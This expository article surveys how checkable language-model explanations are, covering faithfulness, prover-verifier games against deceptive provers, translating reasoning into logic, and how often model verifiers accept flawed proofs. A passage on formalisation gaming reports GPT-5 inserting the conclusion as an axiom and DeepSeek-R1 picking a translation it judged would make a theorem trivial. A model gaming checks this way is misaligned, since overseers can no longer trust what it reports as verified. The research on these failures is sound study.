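# Verifiable explanations from language models: revision after rejection, training for checkability, and provider incentives

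## What makes an explanation verifiable?

An explanation here means the reasons a language model gives for an answer, whether or not those reasons produced the answer. Doctors, lawyers and researchers increasingly have to decide whether to act on such explanations. An explanation is verifiable to the extent that a verifier, which may be a person, another language model or a program, can tell whether it is right.

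For example, a benefit requires two years of continuous residence and an income under $30,000. Mara moved in on 1 March 2023, applies on 1 June 2025 and earns $28,000. A language model outputs that she qualifies because she "has lived here over two years and earns under $30,000".

A caseworker who checks this explanation has to establish that its premises are true. The move-in date and income must match Mara's lease and tax return, and the model's answer must rely on a correct reading of the rule. The caseworker also has to establish that the inference is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. It isn't valid as written, because the rule requires continuous residence and the explanation gives only the length of residence. Suppose Mara spent August and September 2023 living in another city. She has still lived here for 25 months in total, so every statement in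 the explanation is true, but her current stretch began on 1 October 2023 and is only 20 months long. If the rule treats that absence as a break, she does not qualify. The inference needs the unstated premise that she never moved away, and the caseworker has to notice that this premise is missing before looking for evidence of it.

### Four properties that come apart

An explanation can accompany a correct answer, contain a valid argument, persuade its reader, or report what actually influenced the model's answer, which researchers call faithfulness. Mara's case shows how each of these properties can occur without the others, so we can't safely infer one from another.

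| Property | What it depends on | A case where another property is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Whether Mara qualifies | She never left, so the answer is right, but the stated argument skips continuity and is invalid |
| Valid argument | Whether the conclusion follows from the premises | The model misreads a move-in date of 1 March 2024 as 2023 and reasons without a gap to a wrong answer |
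| Persuasive text | Whether the reader accepts it | A fluent letter cites a two-year lease that Mara never signed, and the caseworker approves |
| Faithful account | Whether the stated reasons influenced the answer | Her postcode drove the approval and the explanation reports exactly that, which is no argument for eligibility |

Correct answers with bad reasoning seem to be common, at least in small models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 chains of thought (the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer) from three small models. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of correct answers came with reasoning that scored below the paper's own quality cut-off. The exact percentages are uncertain because automatic scoring of reasoning is error-prone. For *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, an expert reviewed the steps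 that a language-model judge had flagged in correct answers and confirmed only 7 of the 15 as errors. Even with an arithmetic checker, the judge found only 36% of the flawed steps in the benchmark.

Persuasiveness is probably the property of explanations that misleads people most. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates a model's answers to hard entrance-exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong, and most participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. Those who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the correct answers and 54% of the wrong ones. These figures were 74% and 58% for participants who also saw an explanation written afterwards to argue for the answer, and 75% and 54% for those who saw the model's chain of thought. Palod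 et al. conclude that both kinds of text increase acceptance regardless of correctness, but chains of thought did not increase acceptance of wrong answers. The explanations written afterwards increased it by only four points, which could easily be noise with 25 people per condition.

The same study distinguishes persuasion from faithfulness. DeepSeek R1 produced the answers, and DeepSeek V3 wrote after-the-fact arguments for them without access to what had happened inside R1. Participants rated those arguments helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for R1's own chain of thought. Readers cannot tell from the text alone which reasons influenced a model, because finding that out requires experiments on the model.

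### Completeness and soundness

A good verifier must accept correct solutions and reject incorrect ones. A caseworker who approves every application, or refuses every one, fails one of these requirements. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition of good checking from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a prover supplies a solution and a verifier checks it. In the paper, the prover is the model that writes the explanation.

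Completeness means the verifier accepts correct explanations from a cooperative prover. Soundness means the verifier rejects incorrect explanations, even from a prover set up to deceive it. A false acceptance occurs when the verifier accepts an incorrect explanation.

In symbols, let *x* be a problem and π(*x*) the cooperative prover's solution. Let *c* be 1 if a solution is correct and 0 if not, and let *v* be 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if the verifier rejects it. Then, with slightly simplified notation, the definitions are:

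$$\text{Completeness:}\quad \forall x:\; c(x,\pi(x)) = v(x,\pi(x)) = 1$$

$$\text{Soundness:}\quad \forall \pi' \in \mathcal{H},\ \forall x:\; c(x,\pi'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$$

The set $\mathcal{H}$ is the family of models from which a deceptive prover might come. Restricting this set matters because a verifier that resists deception by one family of models may fail against a more capable one. The completeness condition also requires the prover to be right every time.

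No real model or person meets these conditions. Kirchner and colleagues therefore settle for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most of its correct solutions and rarely accepts incorrect ones from provers with only limited training in deception. They try to meet these relaxed conditions with prover-verifier games, which train the two models against each other.

In these experiments, which use grade-school maths problems, a program sets *c* by comparing the final answer with a known one. A solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning therefore counts as correct, and a verifier that accepts it has made no mistake by this standard. In Mara's case, *c* would equal 1 whenever she does qualify, even though the explanation omits the premise about continuity. A definition of soundness for explanations, rather than answers, needs a *c* that depends on whether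 the argument is correct, which somebody has to judge.

### What different verifiers can settle

A person can look at Mara's lease, call her landlord and decide whether two months away should break continuity, which depends partly on the rule's purpose. But people are slow, and Palod and colleagues' participants accepted about half of the wrong answers they saw.

A language model reads ordinary prose quickly and may well flag that "over two years" is weaker than "continuous". Without access to records, it cannot tell whether Mara moved away. The expert review for *EngTrace* also suggests that many of the model's objections will be mistaken.

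A logic solver is a program that checks whether a conclusion must follow from premises, all written in a formal language. Mara's rule might become *C* ∧ *L* → *Q*: continuous residence and low income together imply that she qualifies. The explanation supplies *R* ∧ *L*, where *R* is "over two years in total". A solver would report that *Q* does not follow unless someone added a premise that leads from *R* to *C*. It would therefore catch the gap that a hurried reader misses, but it would not check whether the added premise is true or whether the formula captures what the drafters of the rule meant.

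Other programs answer narrower questions, such as how many months separate two dates or whether a piece of code passes its tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied two coding benchmarks whose tests cover only some of the cases a program must handle. Some incorrect programs passed, and weaker models produced more of them. A verifier's false acceptance rate therefore depends on whose work it is checking.

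Readers usually can't tell from an explanation alone whether its premises are true. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) rewrote models' explanations to make errors easier to spot, using language models in place of human raters. On factual questions, tidier formatting and simpler wording had small and inconsistent effects. Annotating individual claims with verdicts from a stronger model that acted as fact-checker helped for all three models and on both sets of questions, because the verdicts added information that the original explanations did not contain.

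### How much an acceptance is worth

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct explanations and 20% of wrong ones. If 60 of 100 explanations are correct, it accepts 54 correct ones and 8 wrong ones, so 87% of the explanations it accepts are correct. If the questions get harder and only 20 of 100 explanations are correct, the same verifier, with the same acceptance rates, accepts 18 correct ones and 16 wrong ones, so only 53% of the explanations it accepts are correct.

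*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) has a compact notation for this. Let τ be the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, *f* the share of wrong ones that it accepts, and *p* the share that are correct to begin with. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is then

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}$$

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an explanation is correct by τ/*f*, which is 4.5 here. Odds of 60 to 40 become 6.75 to 1, while odds of 20 to 80 become only 1.125 to 1. In the harder case, a verifier that accepted every correct explanation would raise the probability that an accepted explanation is correct from 53% to only 56%. Reaching 87% with τ unchanged would require cutting the false acceptance rate from 20% to about 3%.

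*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measures a verifier's contribution as the share of answers that are correct after filtering minus the share correct before. By this measure, the verifier contributes more in the harder case (33 percentage points against 27), but only 53% of the answers it accepts there are correct. Having the model redraft until an answer passes doesn't help, because with enough attempts the share of correct results settles at the same 53%. Stroebl and colleagues stress this ceiling because no amount of extra computing raises it.

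The share of accepted answers that are wrong, which Palod and colleagues call "false trust", depends partly on how often the model is wrong. They measured 42% for chains of thought in an experiment where they made half the answers wrong. If the model had been right nine times in ten, and participants had accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, false trust would have been about 7%.

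High accuracy can also hide a useless verifier, since a rater who accepts everything from a model that is right 90% of the time scores 90%, as Zhu and colleagues point out. Their measure gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers that a rater judged correctly and incorrectly without the explanation. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to score lower on it. This may be partly a selection effect, since a strong model's remaining mistakes are presumably subtle. Zhu and colleagues also asked 19 students to judge answers to competition maths problems, and the students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. Each student made eight judgements of each kind, so the gap is four judgements out of 152. It is hard to conclude from this that the explanations did harm, though they plainly didn't help much.

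So far we have assumed that the 20% is an average over ordinary mistakes. A prover that can try ten different wrong explanations, each with an independent 20% chance of acceptance, will get at least one accepted 89% of the time. This is why soundness is defined against a deceptive prover.

### Whether checking is all that explanations are for

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people decide whether to follow an AI's advice only to the extent that they let people verify that advice. In its clearest example, an AI answers that a maze has a route to the exit and draws the route as its explanation. Finding a route may take a long search, but anyone can trace a drawn one and see whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, when an AI labels a film review positive and highlights the most influential phrases, the highlights may look reasonable even if the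 rest of the review calls the film terrible. People can only find out by reading the rest.

Checkability also depends on the question. If the maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest, a path to one exit is little help, but the shortest paths to all three would probably be enough. Some checks can confirm an answer but not refute it. A drawn route that runs through a wall does not show that no route exists, and a caseworker who spots the fault in Mara's explanation still has to work out from scratch whether she qualifies.

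Fok and Weld support the thesis with a table of 29 experimental comparisons. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence without any explanation. But Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, so the table illustrates the thesis more than it tests it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a later fact-checking experiment with a consistent result. Explanations that extracted the relevant evidence did not lead people to follow wrong advice more than no explanation did, although the study used only one type of model.

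For the many decisions that have no equivalent of a drawn route, Patil and Heinrichs (2022) propose a different kind of check in *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability*. A system that predicts a mental illness from a brain scan would also predict the patient's age and sex, which the doctor already knows. If the system gets those right, the doctor has some reason to trust the diagnosis. Patil and Heinrichs acknowledge that this isn't conclusive proof, that nobody yet knows which extra predictions suit which task, and that badly chosen ones could make the system less accurate. The extra predictions should be fairly independent of the diagnosis, so that the system is unlikely to get them all wrong together, but they must also draw on the same internal representation or they degrade performance. In terms of the arithmetic above, correct predictions of age and sex raise the starting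 odds that the diagnosis is right, but they don't check an argument for it.

The more serious reply to Fok and Weld is that people want explanations for purposes other than accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) gives the example of contesting a decision. Suppose the benefits office turns Mara down. She may agree with the office on every date and figure but dispute its view that two months away counts as a break. She can only dispute that view if she knows the refusal rested on it. The office also needs to know why a mistake happened to avoid repeating it.

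Fok and Weld can accept much of this, because they confine their claim to individual decisions and leave out debugging and audits. The real difference is over faithfulness, which they think matters little for a one-off decision because an after-the-fact justification will do if it checks out. Faithfulness matters a great deal for an appeal. If the office's letter cites Mara's income when the decision was based on the absence, she will spend her appeal on the wrong point. Buijsman concedes that current methods for explaining AI systems mostly fall short of what an appeal needs. He also cites studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI advice, and in some of these the researchers had designed the explanations to make the advice easier to check.

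## Can reasoning in ordinary language be translated into logic and checked?

A logic solver can check whether Mara's eligibility follows from the model's reasons only after someone has written the rule and the reasons in a formal language. Researchers increasingly use language models for this translation, which they call autoformalisation. They usually translate into first-order logic, which names individuals (*mara*), gives them properties and relations (*LowIncome(mara)*) and combines these with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "if ... then" (→), "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). To test an argument, a solver searches for a possible situation in which every premise is true and the conclusion is false. If it can prove that there is none, the argument is valid.

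### How VeriCoT checks a chain of thought

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks a chain of thought this way, one step at a time. The system keeps a set of established statements, which starts out empty. A language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the experiments) translates each step into a notation that the solver Z3 can read, declaring new names only when existing ones won't do. If the model still can't express the step after several attempts, VeriCoT records it as *untranslatable* and moves on.

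Z3 then compares the translated step with the stock. If the stock implies that the step is false, VeriCoT records a *contradiction*. If the stock implies the step, the step joins the stock. Often the stock implies neither, and the language model then looks for premises that would make the step follow, either in the question and source documents or in common sense. Z3 discards any that conflict with the stock. If the stock and the remaining premises together imply the step, the step and those premises join the stock. Otherwise, VeriCoT records the step as *ungrounded*. Optionally, a language model also judges whether the source supports each premise. The chain passes only if every step does.

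The paper's worked example is another benefits case. A child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with a parent, and Charlie, born in 2005, lives with his parent Bob. Z3 cannot derive the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" from his birth year alone, because it has no definition of age. The language model supplies the missing premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year, and Z3 confirms the step. The next step, that children of 18 or younger who live with a parent qualify, follows from the document's broader rule for children under 21, and the conclusion that Charlie qualifies also follows.

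VeriCoT's failure labels are imprecise. Feng and colleagues write that it would have reported an inconsistency if the step had put Charlie's age at "at most 15". By their own definitions, that step should be labelled ungrounded, since someone who is at most 18 may also be at most 15. In an example from the appendix, a model's solution to a puzzle about animals includes the claim that the mouse eating the tiger is the only case of one animal eating another. The claim is false because the puzzle states that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT still labelled it ungrounded, because it had never added the fact about the rabbit to its stock of premises.

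### Mara's explanation in logic

The benefit rule becomes

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Continuous}(x) \land \text{LowIncome}(x) \rightarrow \text{Qualifies}(x)\big)$$

where *Continuous(x)* means that *x* has lived here continuously for two years. The explanation supplies *TwoYears(mara)* ∧ *LowIncome(mara)*, where *TwoYears* means two years in total. *Qualifies(mara)* does not follow, because *TwoYears* and *LowIncome* can be true of Mara while *Continuous* and *Qualifies* are false.

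Two more premises would repair the argument:

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{TwoYears}(x) \land \neg\text{MovedAway}(x) \rightarrow \text{Continuous}(x)\big), \qquad \neg\text{MovedAway}(\textit{mara})$$

Now the conclusion follows, and the caseworker knows what to look up. But a model looking for the missing premise could just as easily offer ∀*x* (*TwoYears(x)* → *Continuous(x)*), meaning that anyone with two years' residence has lived here continuously. This premise is false, but it also makes the conclusion follow and conflicts with nothing in the stock, so only the optional judge could reject it.

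Suppose instead that the translator drops the word "continuous" from the rule:

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{TwoYears}(x) \land \text{LowIncome}(x) \rightarrow \text{Qualifies}(x)\big)$$

*Qualifies(mara)* now follows immediately, so the explanation passes whether or not she moved away. The solver works correctly, but it checks the argument against a rule that doesn't exist. The explanation also passes if the translator keeps the rule intact but renders "has lived here over two years" as *Continuous(mara)*, a charitable reading that a helpful model might well choose.

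### What a pass predicts

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on ProofWriter (synthetic puzzles made of facts and rules), SARA (questions about tax law) and BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts). The last column below gives the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds that the answer is correct. This is τ/*f* from the previous section, calculated from their figures.

| Dataset | Chains | Share that passed | Correct answers, all chains | Correct answers, passing chains | Change in odds |
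|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 400 | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | × 5.1 |
| SARA | 367 | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | × 1.7 |
| BioASQ | 340 | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | × 1.2 |

VeriCoT passed far more chains than the alternatives in the same experiment. Explanation-Refiner, an earlier system in which a theorem prover guides repairs, passed 14.8%, 6.8% and 1.5%. But the paper's claim that validation strongly predicts correct answers holds only for the puzzles. On BioASQ, 72 or 73 of the 86 chains that passed had correct answers, compared with about 70 expected among 86 chains picked at random.

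VeriCoT can be justified in rejecting a chain with a correct answer, because the reasoning behind it may still be bad. Passing a chain with a wrong answer is harder to excuse, because a valid argument from true premises cannot reach a false conclusion. About eleven ProofWriter chains passed with wrong answers. Each contains a mistranslation or a bad premise that the checks missed, unless the benchmark's label is wrong or the steps stopped short of the answer.

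### Why translation is hard

Unstated premises are probably the largest obstacle. Writers leave out whatever they expect readers to know, but a solver can use only the premises it is given. Without its search for missing premises, VeriCoT passed only 3.3% of chains on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. A verifier of ordinary prose must therefore reject nearly everything or use a language model to fill the gaps. In SARA's tax cases, a judge model rated 84% of the common-sense premises acceptable, but the judge is also a language model and its ratings may be wrong.

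Many sentences also have more than one correct translation. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, give the example "Every student read a book", which can mean that each student read some book or other, or that there is one book they all read:

$$\forall y\,\big(\text{Student}(y) \to \exists x\,(\text{Book}(x) \land \text{Read}(y,x))\big)$$

$$\exists x\,\big(\text{Book}(x) \land \forall y\,(\text{Student}(y) \to \text{Read}(y,x))\big)$$

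An inference that is valid on the second reading may be invalid on the first. Clark and Katz cite audits of translation datasets in which people found real ambiguity in up to 48% of sentences. Mara's rule is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whether the two years must run up to the date of application. A translator picks one reading and usually doesn't record which one.

Symbol names cause trouble because a solver attaches no meaning to them. Putra, Basuki and colleagues (*NL2Logic*, 2026) point out that a system that translates sentences separately may turn "John is the father of Alice" and "John is the parent of Alice" into two unrelated predicates, so that the second no longer follows from the first. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, 2026) argue from cases like this that nobody can judge a formula without a list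 of its symbols and their intended meanings. The choice of symbols also limits later inferences. If *PassedSomeExam(x)* stands for "x passed some exam", no later step can use the formula to determine which exam x passed.

Hedged and vague statements often can't be translated. VeriCoT failed on a chain of reasoning about tax that included "there might be jurisdictional implications", because its logic can't express that something might be true. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by deleting sentences that contain expressions such as "possible" or "not necessarily" before translation. This keeps the system running, but it then checks a more confident chain than the model wrote. To translate a vague statement such as "Mara has lived here a good while", the translator would have to invent an exact threshold.

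Some solvers can handle reasoning that others can't. In the same study, "Airbus made more revenue than Boeing last year" was translated with a "greater than" sign, which that system's logic did not allow, whereas Z3 handles simple arithmetic. Other reasoning isn't deductive. A caseworker weighs considerations to decide whether Mara's absence counts as a break. A translator can write that decision down as a premise, but the solver can't check how the caseworker weighed the considerations.

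A solver cannot determine whether the premises are true. For example, a VeriCoT chain about drug delivery failed because the source gave 1,000 daltons as the limit for molecules passing through a certain membrane channel, and the language model had added the premise that all the drug molecules in question are heavier. A biochemist would have to judge whether the chain deserved to fail. Contradictory premises are especially dangerous because any conclusion follows from them. Putra and colleagues warn that a translation error can create such a contradiction, so they recommend first checking that the premises can all be true together.

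### The translator as an unverified part of the verifier

A solver's proof is about formulas, so a verifier for ordinary prose needs a translator as well as a solver. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) notes that a formula with the wrong quantifier, operator or predicate still obeys the grammar of the logic, so parsers and theorem provers cannot detect the error. The verifier's soundness can therefore be no better than the accuracy of the translator, a language model whose translations are not proven correct. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this limit in VeriCoT, which can prove that the translated chain follows from the premises it found but cannot guarantee that the original chain or those premises are correct.

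The risk grows if the prover also translates the argument, since it could choose whatever translation gets the argument accepted. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this. The models had to translate 303 logic problems into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs, and prove or refute each conclusion. In some conditions, the researchers told the models to prove a particular answer, right or wrong, and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. When the models translated and proved in a single pass, they mostly reported failure rather than forcing a proof, and the researchers found no evidence of systematic gaming.

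Splitting the work into two stages, with the translation fixed before the proof began, caused more problems. GPT-5 added axioms during the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs, and the new axiom was most often the conclusion itself. A program can catch this by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms, but it made errors in the translation stage that were harder to find. In one problem, the premises described a win at a location and the conclusion described it as a win at an event held there, so the argument needed a rule to connect them. DeepSeek-R1 noted that reading the premise as a win at the event "would make the theorem trivial", then chose that reading and proved the theorem. This is a published example of the same kind of error as the dropped "continuous". The judge model that looked for unfaithful translations also missed at least one obvious case, in which "a design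 by Max" was translated as a design that Max adores.

### How accurate are the translations?

Zheng and colleagues built a system called MATP around Vampire, an automated theorem prover. They collected 10,830 chains of thought from ten models on 1,083 problems. GPT-4o translated each chain's premises, conclusion and steps together, which helps keep names consistent. Vampire tests a step by adding its negation to the premises and trying to derive a contradiction. If it finds one, the step is true given the premises. If adding the step itself leads to a contradiction, the step is false. If Vampire finds no contradiction either way, the step is unknown.

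MATP then checks whether the true steps are enough to prove the conclusion. This distinguishes a proof with a harmless error from a list of true statements that doesn't prove the conclusion. In one puzzle, the question was whether Fiona is not big. GPT-3.5 gave the right answer, but its reasoning correctly showed that Anne is big instead.

On a hand-labelled sample of 600 chains, MATP's step labels had macro F1 scores of 94, 91 and 84 out of 100 on the three datasets. Macro F1 gives equal weight to the true, false and unknown labels. GPT-4o, which MATP uses to translate the steps for Vampire, scored between 45 and 49 when asked to judge them directly.

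But MATP checked its translations against the benchmark's answers, which a caseworker would not have. Whenever Vampire's verdict on the conclusion disagreed with the benchmark's answer, GPT-4o translated the problem again, up to three attempts, and MATP set aside the chains that still failed. On FOLIO, the dataset closest to everyday English, it set aside 32%. Without the benchmark's answers to check against, many of those bad translations would have produced definite verdicts.

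The FOLIO results show that a translation can be syntactically valid without preserving the original meaning. Vampire could run 96% of the translations, but its verdict matched the known answer in only 71% of those. One translation of "either a plant or an animal" allowed both. In another chain, the step "a pet dog is a type of pet" was translated as "every dog is a pet", and MATP marked a correct step as unknown.

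*NL2Logic* shows the gap between valid syntax and correct verdicts more clearly. Its system has a language model find the outermost structure of a sentence, such as an "or" or an "all", and then repeat the process on each part. An ordinary program turns the resulting tree into code, so the syntax is almost always valid. With the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, 99% of the translated FOLIO sentences had valid syntax, but only 40% of the verdicts were right, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible labels. With the same model, an earlier method that restricts the output word by word produced valid syntax only 81% of the time but got 61% of the verdicts right. Putra and colleagues suggest that some sentences don't divide neatly from the top down. Their parser also had trouble with hidden negations, turning "unable to walk" into "not unable to walk" and back in an endless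 loop.

| System on FOLIO | Valid syntax | Verdict matches known answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Vampire (Zheng and colleagues) | 96% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 27B, *NL2Logic* (Putra and colleagues) | 99% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B, word-by-word restriction (Putra and colleagues) | 81% | 61% |
| GPT-5 with Lean, free choice of answer (Kim and colleagues) | 98% | 85% |

These rows use different samples and scoring rules, so only the two Gemma rows can be compared closely. The GPT-5 figure still suggests that better models translate better, and the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 results probably understate how well current systems do. Brunello and colleagues also report that leading reasoning models translate well when given the list of symbols in advance.

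The right-hand column also measures only indirectly whether a translation preserves meaning. A wrong formula can yield the right verdict by luck. If the argument needs background knowledge, even a correct formula can yield the wrong verdict. FOLIO also contains incorrect reference translations, and Brunello and colleagues cite evidence that these errors substantially distort reported performance.

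### Checking the translation

*FOL-Proof* uses grammar to check a language model's translation of a sentence into logic instead of producing one. It derives the sentence's possible readings from a hand-built grammar of English and converts each into logic by fixed rules. A solver then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. If the grammar can't cover the sentence, the system abstains. In principle, it should catch a translation that drops "continuous", because every reading of the sentence includes that word.

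Clark and Katz tested this on 2,000 long sentences, each paired with a logical formula. Half of the formulas contained one deliberate error. *FOL-Proof* judged every pair correctly. The best of three small language models used as judges accepted 99% of the correct formulas but caught only half of the errors. Larger models would presumably do better.

When *FOL-Proof* had to certify every premise before a reasoning program could answer, all the answers were right, but the program answered only 26% of questions on ProofWriter and 57% and 70% on two similar datasets. These datasets use simple, repetitive sentences, and the program would probably answer a smaller share of questions about a statute. The grammar also allows readings that no speaker intends. For example, the system certified formulas meaning "no A is P" as translations of "some A is not P".

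Back-translation checks a translation into logic without needing a grammar. A language model turns the formula back into English, and a second translation turns that English into logic again. The original translation passes if the two formulas are equivalent. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies this check to software requirements before a solver looks for conflicts among them.

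A wrong formula can still pass the round-trip check. If the formula for the benefit rule omits "continuous", it translates into English as "anyone with two years' residence and a low income qualifies", which translates back into the same wrong formula. In Clark and Katz's tests with small models, this kind of check caught only 22% of deliberate errors on ProofWriter and 16% on another dataset. On the long sentences it caught nearly all the errors, but only because it rejected almost everything, including 99% of the correct formulas.

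The English version therefore has to be compared with the original text, and a person could do that. The most encouraging evidence that people can do it well comes from a neighbouring field. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) gave reviewers readable summaries of the rules that control access to cloud systems. Accuracy in reviewing changes, the hardest part of the task, rose from 39% to 93%. Those rules were already formal, however, so the reviewers did not have to judge a translation from ordinary English. Feng and colleagues argue that VeriCoT's list of premises helps users inspect a chain of reasoning, but they had a language model rate the premises and did not test users.

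Mara's caseworker could put the rule next to an English version of the formula and look for "continuous" in both, which takes seconds if she knows to look. Even specialists can miss such slips. One of the worked examples in *NL2Logic* is a sentence according to which Rina is either a student who doesn't know that caffeine is a drug or a non-student who does. The formula in the published figure is

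$$\big(\text{Student}(\textit{rina}) \land \text{Aware}(\textit{rina})\big) \lor \big(\neg\text{Student}(\textit{rina}) \land \neg\text{Aware}(\textit{rina})\big)$$

which, if *Aware* means what it seems to mean, has the two cases the wrong way round.

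## How reliably do language models check written reasoning?

A language model can also check a prose explanation without translating it into logic. Some researchers ask the model for a single verdict on the whole text. Some train a process reward model, which scores each step, and count a step as wrong if its score falls below a threshold. Others ask for a written critique, in which the model discusses the steps before labelling them. For Mara's explanation, the output might be "invalid", a low score for the step "has lived here over two years", or a comment that two years in total need not be continuous. The caseworker can learn what to look up only from the critique, but she then has to decide whether it is right.

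### Why researchers test verifiers on mathematical proofs

Most of the detailed evidence comes from mathematical proofs. A proof usually has no final number to compare with an answer key, so the verifier has to judge the reasoning. The problem supplies the premises, so nobody needs to consult outside documents. Mathematicians also largely agree on what counts as a valid step, which lets researchers count a verifier's mistakes by comparing its judgments with expert labels.

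Checking proofs therefore leaves out much of the caseworker's job, such as finding out whether Mara moved away and deciding whether two months' absence matters. But the proofs in these tests are far harder to follow than a benefits letter, so a verifier that fails on them might still do well on Mara's explanation.

Even in mathematics, expert labels contain mistakes. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025) cites an estimate that experts labelled one large collection of proofs correctly 90.4% of the time. The open model GPT-OSS-120B already matched 87.7% of their labels, which leaves little room to measure better verifiers.

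They also tested a rule on this collection that uses no mathematics. It predicts "correct" only if the text contains three dashes in a row and the problem doesn't mention a triangle. The rule matched 65% of the labels, more than GPT-4.1 did. It works because models often fail at geometry and the models that wrote more correct proofs also used dashes to separate sections. High accuracy on a collection like this is therefore weak evidence that a verifier follows the argument.

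### How often flawed proofs pass

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding test. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They marked 780 steps wrong, counting any step that contained a mistake, lacked enough justification or depended on an earlier mistake.

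A verifier that accepted every step would agree with 58% of these labels. Pandit and colleagues therefore use a balanced score. In terms of τ and *f*, the shares of correct and wrong items that the verifier accepts, the score is

$$\frac{2\,\tau\,(1-f)}{\tau + (1-f)}$$

A verifier that accepts everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 50 out of 100.

Of the 29 verifiers, GPT-5 did best at labelling steps, with a score of 86. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60, GPT-4.1 scored 25 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 18. The weak verifiers accepted nearly every step, including the wrong ones. Process reward models did badly too. One of the best, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored only 37, though it had scored 78 at finding the first error on an older benchmark with many easier problems. A likely reason is that such models learn to predict whether a step could still lead to the right final answer, and an unjustified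 step often can.

Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted two mistaken steps when used as a verifier. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point and went on as if it held everywhere. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 divided an argument into cases and left one out. Treating "over two years" as "continuous" is a similar mistake, because it replaces the claim that the facts support with a stronger one.

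Pandit and colleagues find some grounds for optimism when they compare how well models solve problems with how well they check their own solutions. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude each judged a larger share of their own steps accurately than they had written correctly. But this is a low bar, because a model that accepts all of its own steps gets equal shares, and one that rejects slightly more incorrect steps than correct ones does better at checking than at solving.

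Kong, Wu and colleagues (*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, 2026) tested newer models on 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, labelled by experts with PhD-level training. The table shows six of the eleven verifiers. "Change in odds" is again τ/*f*.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Change in odds | Balanced score | Balanced score with reasons graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
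| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 26.7% | × 3.0 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | × 2.7 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 33.1% | × 2.5 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | × 1.8 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | × 1.6 | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 61.3% | × 1.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss-120b accept nearly all valid proofs, but also more than half of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5 is stricter, but it accepted 112 flawed proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. In nearly all of these mistaken rejections, it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious mistake. If one proof in ten were valid, a proof that GPT-5.5 accepted would have only about a 25% chance of being valid.

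These figures probably understate how well verifiers do on ordinary proofs. Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a smaller verifier had given different verdicts in repeated checks, and dropped those that were easy to judge. Their scoring instructions also count a proof as incorrect if it has only minor, repairable slips, so some of the "flawed" proofs that verifiers accepted may have been essentially right.

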